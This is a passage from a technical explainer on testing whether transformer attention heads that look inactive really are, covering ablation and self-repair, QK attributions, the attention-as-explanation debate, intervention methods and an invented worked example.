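Other heads had made up for the loss. Eight of them, which Wang and colleagues call Backup Name Movers, had contributed little before and now raised the right name's score. Four of these behave much like the original Name Movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. The negative heads also lowered the right name's score less than before, and head 10.7 began to raise it.

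An ablation can have almost no effect even when the removed heads were writing large, useful vectors. It can also make an important set of heads look like a complete explanation. Wang and colleagues explained the task with 26 of the model's 144 heads, then searched for sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model would make the two behave differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference. Such a gap can only come from parts of the model outside the circuit, so some parts that had looked safe to ignore mattered once certain other heads were removed.

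A recent study puts numbers on this kind of self-repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran the same task on larger models and removed the heads that contribute most to the right name. They split the result into

$$\text{harm} = \text{deficit} - \text{release} - \text{backup} - \text{normalisation}.$$

The deficit is the removed heads' direct contribution to the logit difference, and the harm is how far the logit difference falls when they are removed. Release is how much less is subtracted by heads that suppress the logit difference, like the negative heads above. Backup is the net change in the contributions of all the other heads and feedforward layers. The last term comes from rescaling the residual stream before the model computes its logits.

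With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, release, backup and normalisation together restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Release supplied 0.32 and backup 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

Smaller models repaired more. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family after removing heads worth 0.5 in each. The model with 410 million parameters ended up slightly better than before, by about 0.05, while the one with 12 billion lost about 0.38. In a second experiment, they removed a little more and kept the compensating heads from reacting by fixing their outputs at the last word to their normal values:

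| Model | Direct contribution removed | Harm | Harm with compensating heads fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the small model, almost all the harm from ablation had been hidden. At least on this task, then, an ablation with no visible effect is weaker evidence that a head is inactive in a small model than in a large one. This complicates circuit analysis, which often uses small models because they are easier to study.

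"Repair" may be the wrong word for some of this. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal from an important component in steps instead of deleting it, and found that later components responded roughly in proportion, with no threshold at which they switched on. On this account, the later components were already opposing the signal, and an ablation only removes what they were opposing. Seven of the ten heads they could test on the names task in GPT-2 small followed this pattern. The release term of Gupta and colleagues fits this account well, since it consists of suppression that existed before the ablation. If this is right, a head that seems to become active when another is removed may have been active from the start.

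A head's contribution can also look small because several heads share the work. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report preliminary evidence for this in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a substitute for an attention layer, made of 100,000 features that each move information using a mixture of the layer's attention maps. When they limited each feature to a single head's map, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. Scoring heads one at a time could therefore discard several parts of the same computation. Some features attended only to the current token, which suggests that attention heads do some purely local processing, which would appear as a diagonal map.

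If other heads compensate for the loss of a particular head, the model can do without it. But an unchanged answer doesn't show that the head wrote little. Compensation also doesn't support the claim that a head with almost no output is important, because the other heads have nothing to replace.

### Why the head attends there

An attention map shows where a head attends but not why. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so scores of (5, 0, 0) and (0, −5, −5) both give weights of about (0.987, 0.007, 0.007). A bright first column therefore doesn't show whether something raised the first token's score or lowered all the others.

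Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain individual scores with a method called QK attributions. It starts by writing each residual stream vector as a sum of features, directions that each tend to represent one recognisable thing, such as the colour yellow. If $x_i = \sum_m a_m f_m$ and $x_j = \sum_n b_n f_n$, the score becomes

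$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n\, (W_Q f_m)\cdot(W_K f_n),$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term belongs to one pair of features, one at the reading position and one at the position it reads from. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs drive the score.

Kamath and colleagues used this to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found two groups of heads that can attend from the colour word to "banana". Pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score in "concordance heads" and lowers it in "discordance heads", while pairing red with banana has the opposite effects. The output of the concordance heads marks a statement as plausible, and that of the discordance heads marks it as false. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a yellow feature and added a red one in the heads' queries,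 attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

A high attention weight on "banana" could thus mean opposite things in two heads. Someone who tested only true statements might also mistake a discordance head for an unused one, because those statements lack the mismatch that activates it.

QK attributions explain the attention score at each position, but the weight at a position also depends on the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects. To stop the model from repeating a name, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its heads, but on fewer than half as many if they froze the attention patterns of the rest. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later one compensates by starting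 to attend to it.

Luger and colleagues used the QK attributions in HeadVis, Anthropic's tool for browsing heads, to explain a puzzling attention weight. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The attributions showed that the head was responding to a Zambia feature at that position rather than to the word itself. An earlier head had put the feature there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity.

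The head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The contrast was weaker for the other 51 African countries they tried, with a median weight of 0.27. Still, the example shows that a head can easily look inactive on an attention map when it isn't. A bright cell on a word like "a" resembles a sink, and only the features show that the head was using information from that position.

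### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known argument about attention weights began before most of this work. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the words with the highest weights are responsible for a model's prediction. They mainly tested recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks read a text word by word in both directions, then combine the resulting vectors using a single set of attention weights.

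The weights were a poor guide to which words mattered. On film reviews, their average rank correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in simpler models that process each word separately before attention. Very different weights could also give the same prediction. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste", but shifting the attention to "was" left the prediction unchanged. This is probably because a recurrent network has already mixed information from neighbouring words into each vector.

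Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights after training, one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. When they trained models with all attention weights equal, the score on a news-sorting task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the task was no use for studying learned attention.

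They then gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. When identifying patients with diabetes from hospital records, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal ones. It scored 0.503 with alternative weights from a model they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention. The learned weights evidently contain information about which words matter, although the alternative weights worked just as well on a similar task about anaemia.

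Neither paper settles whether a head is inactive. Both studied models with one attention component that feeds the final prediction directly, so no other heads could compensate for it and no residual stream could carry information past it. More importantly, a prediction can depend on the component's output even when changing the weights doesn't affect it. If every value vector is close to (3, 4), any set of weights produces an output close to (3, 4), with a length of about 5. Changing the weights would then have little effect, while deleting the output might ruin the prediction. The equal-weights test has the same limitation, since a component with equal weights still outputs the average of its value vectors.

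*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, which is another reason to check them before applying them to transformers. The argument still encouraged better tools. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists norm-based analysis among the methods that address the problems with raw attention weights.

### Replacing attention maps with programs

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, provide good evidence that attention maps are still informative despite these omissions. They showed a language model a summary of where a head attends in simple stories and asked it to write a short Python program that predicts the head's attention map from the text alone. They did this for every head in four models and matched each head with the program in the whole collection that fitted it best.

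Next they ran the models with the programs' attention maps in place of the heads' own, starting with the best-fitting heads. In GPT-2, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. But when they gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5 to 10% of the heads.

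But many of the easy replacements are probably sinks. Hayes and colleagues score the fit between two maps by adding up the smaller of the two weights in every cell and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. For a row with 0.90 on the first token, a program that always puts everything on the first token scores $0.90/1.10$, or 82%, even though it ignores the other tenth of the head's attention. Hayes and colleagues also observe that many such heads occasionally do something else.

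In TinyLlama, deleting the best-fitting heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that the first heads they replaced are largely sinks that contribute little to the model's predictions. In GPT-2 and the Llama model, replacing heads with programs did less damage than deleting them at every level tested, so some of the replaced heads did contribute to the predictions.

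The programs supplied only the attention weights, while the value vectors and output matrices still came from the trained model.

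## How is a head that looks inactive tested?

To test a head that looks inactive, researchers can score its attention map over many texts, compare the score with chance, measure what the head writes, and then change the head to see whether the model's predictions get worse. The changes come last because they take the most computation. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads on small models but none on their full-scale ones. Because a larger model has more heads and each test takes longer, they estimate that the computation needed to test every head grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters takes about 21 times as much computation to test.

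Here is the procedure in pseudocode, where `|x|` is the length of a vector and `h[i]` is the head output at position `i`.

```
cut every text to N tokens, with BOS in front if the model expects it

for each head, over all texts:
    first    = average of A[i,1] for i = 2..N
    lowest   = smallest A[i,1] for i = 2..N
    diagonal = average of A[i,i] for i = 2..N
    value    = |W_O v[1]| / average of |W_O v[j]| for j = 2..N
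    output   = average of |h[i]| for i = 2..N

chance = (1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N) / (N - 1)
candidates = heads with first or diagonal far above chance

for each candidate, then for groups of candidates:
    for change in (zero, mean, resample, BOS pattern, identity pattern):
        damage = loss with the change - normal loss
```

### Scoring the map

The averages skip row 1, where every head has a weight of 1 on the first token, but the BOS score in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* includes that row.

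The texts need to be varied. Luger and colleagues found that a head's behaviour on a broad range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They already knew that one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps track line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. On general text, the same head also attends from the second part of a year to the first (from "776" to "1" in 1776) and between the pieces of long words. One-line prompts with no years or long words would show none of these behaviours, so the head could easily look inactive.

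Short texts cause another problem. Suppose a head has no preference at all and gives every available token the same weight. Then every cell in row $i$ is $1/i$, including the cell in the first column and the cell on the diagonal. Over all $N$ rows, both averages are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{i} = \frac{H_N}{N},$$

where $H_N$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$. Without row 1, the average is $(H_N - 1)/(N-1)$.

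| Tokens in the text | Chance level, all rows | Chance level, without row 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0065 |

mlxterp's *Tutorial 5*, part of the documentation for a software library that inspects language models, shows what can happen on a short text. It classifies the heads of Llama 3.2 1B using the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a threshold of 0.3. The result is that 510 of the model's 512 heads are "first token" heads. The sentence has nine tokens, or ten with a BOS token, and a head with no preference would average 0.31 or 0.29 over all rows. The threshold is therefore almost exactly the chance level. With ten tokens, a head passes if it gives the first token an average weight of 0.22 in rows 2 to 10, when chance alone gives 0.21.

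The label partly reflects a real preference for the first token. A head with no preference would score as highly on the diagonal as in the first column, but the tutorial labels only 22 heads "current token", so most of the 510 must attend more to the first token than to the current one. However, the threshold can't distinguish a head that slightly prefers the first token from one that attends to almost nothing else.

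Beating chance is only a minimum requirement. On a text of 1,000 tokens, an average first-token weight of 0.05 is almost eight times the chance level, but 95% of the head's attention still goes to other tokens.

### Measuring what the head writes

The next step is to multiply the value vectors and the head output by $W_O$ and measure the lengths of the results. An output length means little by itself, so it has to be compared with something, such as the average output length of the heads in the same layer. The layer-normalised scores of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues make this comparison.

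It also helps to know how much of the output is the same on every text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in models trained for reasoning, splits a head's output at each position into an average and a deviation:

$$h_i = \mu_i + \delta_i .$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the head's average output at position $i$ over a set of reference texts, and $\delta_i$ is whatever is particular to the current text. Over those reference texts, the average squared length splits in the same way:

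$$\text{average of } \lVert h_i\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert \mu_i\rVert^2 + \text{average of } \lVert \delta_i\rVert^2 .$$

If nearly all of the squared length comes from $\mu_i$, the head writes almost the same vector whatever the text contains. If both parts are tiny, the head writes almost nothing. We can measure both parts without intervening on the model and use them to roughly predict the results of interventions.

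### Changing the head

Each test below replaces something in the head and compares the model's predictions with its normal ones. The tests differ in what the head still writes to the residual stream.

| Intervention | What the head writes afterwards | What it means if predictions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | nothing | the model can do without the whole output |
| Mean replacement | its average output, $\mu_i$ | the model needs at most a constant |
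| Resampling | its output on another text | the model doesn't need what differs between the texts |
| BOS pattern | $W_O v_1$ | the model doesn't need the head to read any other token |
| Identity pattern | $W_O v_i$ | the model doesn't need the head to move information |

**Zeroing** is the oldest of these tests for heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits it to Michel and colleagues, who tried it on BERT's 144 heads. Zeroing removes both $\mu_i$ and $\delta_i$, while **mean replacement** removes only $\delta_i$, so the two tests can give opposite results for the same head.

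Suppose a head adds (5, 0) to the residual stream at every position of every text, and the rest of the model adds a number between −1 and 1 to the first entry. A later neuron, trained with the constant in place, subtracts 5 from that entry and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. When the rest of the model supplies 0.5, the neuron receives 5.5 and outputs 0.5. If we zero the head, the neuron receives only 0.5 and outputs 0, as it does on every other text. Zeroing therefore makes the head seem vital, although the head carries no information. If we instead replace the head's output with its average, which is also (5, 0), nothing changes.

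Olsson and colleagues warn that removing a head can "break" neurons in a feedforward layer by shifting their inputs, even if the head has no meaningful role. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly warns that zeroing components irrelevant to a task can give later, relevant components inputs unlike any they normally receive. When the researchers used zeroing to decide which parts of a model to keep, they had to keep more parts to preserve its performance.

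*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) applied mean replacement to the first-layer heads of a model that predicts number sequences. These heads seemed to contribute nothing, as they had almost no direct effect on the output. Replacing their outputs with averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The paper concludes that these heads' outputs hardly depend on the input. The error remained tiny, but it doubled, so the deviations from the average may still be of some use to the model.

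Mean replacement depends on the choice of reference texts. If every text follows one template, the word at position 3 may always be "the", and the average then preserves everything the head writes about that word. If the texts have nothing in common, the average at a position blends unrelated vectors. *Thinking Sparks!* reports this problem with maths questions of varying length and structure. Applying mean replacement to five heads that seemed important for reasoning lowered a model's score from about 60 to about 50, but so did applying it to five comparison heads. The researchers used zeroing instead and treated the results as evidence only of what happens when the heads are completely off.

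**Resampling** avoids blends by using a vector that the head wrote on another text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does this by processing 25 texts together and giving each text the head's output from its neighbour in the batch. However, resampling can insert wrong information as well as remove the right information. If a head copies a name, for example, later layers receive a different name. The choice between resampling and averaging may not matter much in practice. *Successor Heads* (2023), which studies heads that continue series such as days of the week, found that its main results hardly changed when it used resampling instead of averages.

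The docstring study patched activations by resampling them between prompts that differed in only a few words. This test misses a head whose output depends on something the prompts share, such as position, as it did with head 0.4.

### Changing only the attention pattern

The last two interventions in the table replace the attention weights and leave the value vectors and $W_O$ unchanged. The **BOS pattern** sets the weight on the first token to 1 at one or more positions. For a head with a bright first column, this disrupts the model less than zeroing does, because the head writes its usual resting output and later layers receive the kind of input they normally get. In the docstring model, the head with several functions failed this test on prompts designed for each function.

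The **identity pattern** sets each token's attention weight on itself to 1. Suppose a head attends only along the diagonal and writes (2, 0) at names and (−2, 0) at all other words, and a later head uses the first entry to find names. Zeroing the diagonal head's output stops the later head from finding names. Replacing the output with its mean has the same effect, because every word then gets the same value. Imposing the identity pattern changes nothing, because the head already attends that way. Head 0.5 of the docstring model behaves much like this, passing the identity test although the model depends on its output.

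The identity pattern is a poor test of a first-column head. If the BOS token has a short value vector and other tokens have long ones, moving all the attention to the diagonal makes the head active, so the predictions may get worse even if the head had been writing nothing. The same problem can affect tests that spread a head's attention evenly. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studies how models handle ambiguous words, sets a head's query and key matrices to zero. Without biases, this makes all the attention scores equal, so the head writes an average of the available value vectors. The paper calls this "zero-ablation", although the head's output isn't zero. As a useful control, it does the same to another head in the same layer that shows less sign of the behaviour.

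Replacement patterns can also test a specific hypothesis about a head. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes doing this in two-layer models. Scherlis's team compared the loss under an idealised pattern with the loss after removing the head:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{normal}}} .$$

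Making a previous-token head attend exactly to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For an induction head, a pattern of attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and including longer matches added 10 percentage points. If the model can do without a head, the loss difference is close to zero and the percentage recovered is meaningless, so it is better to report the losses themselves.

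A replacement test also needs a wrong pattern for comparison, like the programs from the wrong category that Hayes and colleagues used. If a wrong pattern does no harm either, the test doesn't support the proposed one, because the head may write too little for its attention pattern to matter.

### Freezing the later patterns

Removing a head can affect predictions by changing what later heads copy or by changing where they attend. Olsson and colleagues separate these effects by running the model twice. In the first run, they save every attention pattern. In the second, they zero the head's output and force all the other heads to use their saved patterns. Any damage in this second run comes from losing the content the head supplied. If zeroing the head without fixing the patterns does much more damage, the difference comes mostly from later heads attending to the wrong places.

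Zeroing a head while keeping attention patterns frozen can make an essential head look inactive. For example, a previous-token head helps an induction head find the right position, and the saved patterns already reflect that help. Zeroing the previous-token head may therefore do little harm, even though the induction head couldn't have found the position without it. Anyone using frozen patterns to look for inactive heads should repeat the test without freezing them.

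### Ways to get a wrong result

A missing BOS token is easy to overlook because models differ in whether they expect one. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* finds no consistent practice among recent open models, so the software's default setting may be wrong for a particular model. It also reports that training with or without the token made little difference to performance. Olsson and colleagues accidentally left out the BOS token in their test for copying, and they note that some heads that match earlier tokens on real text would get abnormally low scores on their test sequences without it.

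Padding can cause similar errors. To process texts of different lengths together, software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If these go on the left, the first column of the map belongs to a dummy token and the BOS token is further right. If they go on the right, the averages include rows for dummy tokens. Cutting all texts to the same length avoids both problems and gives them the same chance level.

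Testing heads one at a time can miss heads that can substitute for each other. Olsson and colleagues give the example of a feedforward layer that relies on two heads but works reasonably well with either. Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute, since even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. Removing all the candidates together takes less. If performance doesn't drop, the model can do without the whole group on the texts tested. If it does drop, restoring half of the group at a time helps to find the heads responsible.

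*Successor Heads* measures a head's direct effect without letting later components compensate for the change. The researchers run the model normally, then subtract the head's output from the final residual stream and add its replacement. This misses any effect the head has through later layers, so a small direct effect is weak evidence that an early head is inactive.

The choice of measure can also hide what a head does. Replacing heads in GPT-2 with the programs of Hayes and colleagues increased perplexity on ordinary text less than deleting the heads did, but the two interventions had nearly the same effect on multiple-choice benchmarks until about half the heads were gone.

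Some measures improve when a head is removed. Olsson and colleagues measure learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing a head that was not an induction head usually raised this score, probably because the model got worse at ordinary prediction, so context could help it more. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) measures how well a model's word probabilities predict human reading times. In one small model, removing the heads that behaved most like induction heads tended to improve the match, but results across models were mixed. A head can therefore be helpful, harmful or irrelevant depending on the measure.

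### An invented head, from map to conclusion

The following head and its numbers are invented. The head belongs to a model with a BOS token, and the test uses 500 varied texts of 100 tokens each.

The head's average attention weight is 0.91 on the first token, far above the chance level of 0.042, and 0.03 on the diagonal, slightly below chance. The first-token weight falls as low as 0.10, so the head attends mostly to other tokens at one or more positions.

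After multiplication by $W_O$, the BOS token's value vector has length 2.0 and an ordinary token's has length 8.0. The head's output typically has length 1.9, about half the layer's average of 4.0. The output's constant part has length 1.8, and its deviations from that part typically have length 0.6. The squares are 3.24 and 0.36, so the constant part accounts for 90% of the output's squared length.

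The model's normal loss on these texts is 3.200. The interventions raise it by these amounts:

| Intervention | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0.060 |
| Zeroing with later patterns frozen | 0.050 |
| Mean replacement | 0.004 |
| Resampling | 0.004 |
| BOS pattern | 0.003 |
| Identity pattern | 0.110 |

Zeroing the head's output does fifteen times as much damage as replacing it with its mean, so the model relies mainly on the constant part of that output. Most of the damage from zeroing remains when later heads' attention patterns are frozen, so most of it doesn't come from those heads attending to the wrong places. Forcing the identity pattern does the most damage because it makes the head write a vector of length 8 at every position, so that damage doesn't show whether the head normally moves information.

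The positions with the lowest first-token weights all come just before a closing bracket, and there the head attends to the opening one. On 200 new prompts that should continue with a closing bracket, the BOS pattern lowers the probability of the correct bracket from 0.80 to 0.45, which raises the loss by 0.58 at those positions. If such positions are one in 200 in ordinary text, they account for the whole average rise of 0.003, which is small enough to be mistaken for noise.

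Another head has a similar pattern at brackets. Forcing only that head to attend to BOS lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.70, but forcing both heads to do so lowers it to 0.10. The two heads partly compensate for each other, so testing the second head alone would have made it look almost unnecessary.

| Reading of the map | Measurement | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The head writes almost nothing | Output length 1.9, against a layer average of 4.0 | False: it writes about half as much as an average head, and most of that is constant |
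| The head moves no information between tokens | BOS pattern: loss up 0.003 overall, but the right bracket's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.45 | Nearly true on most of these texts, false before closing brackets |
| The model can do without the head | Zeroing: loss up 0.060; mean replacement: up 0.004 | False for the constant; the rest matters mainly before closing brackets |
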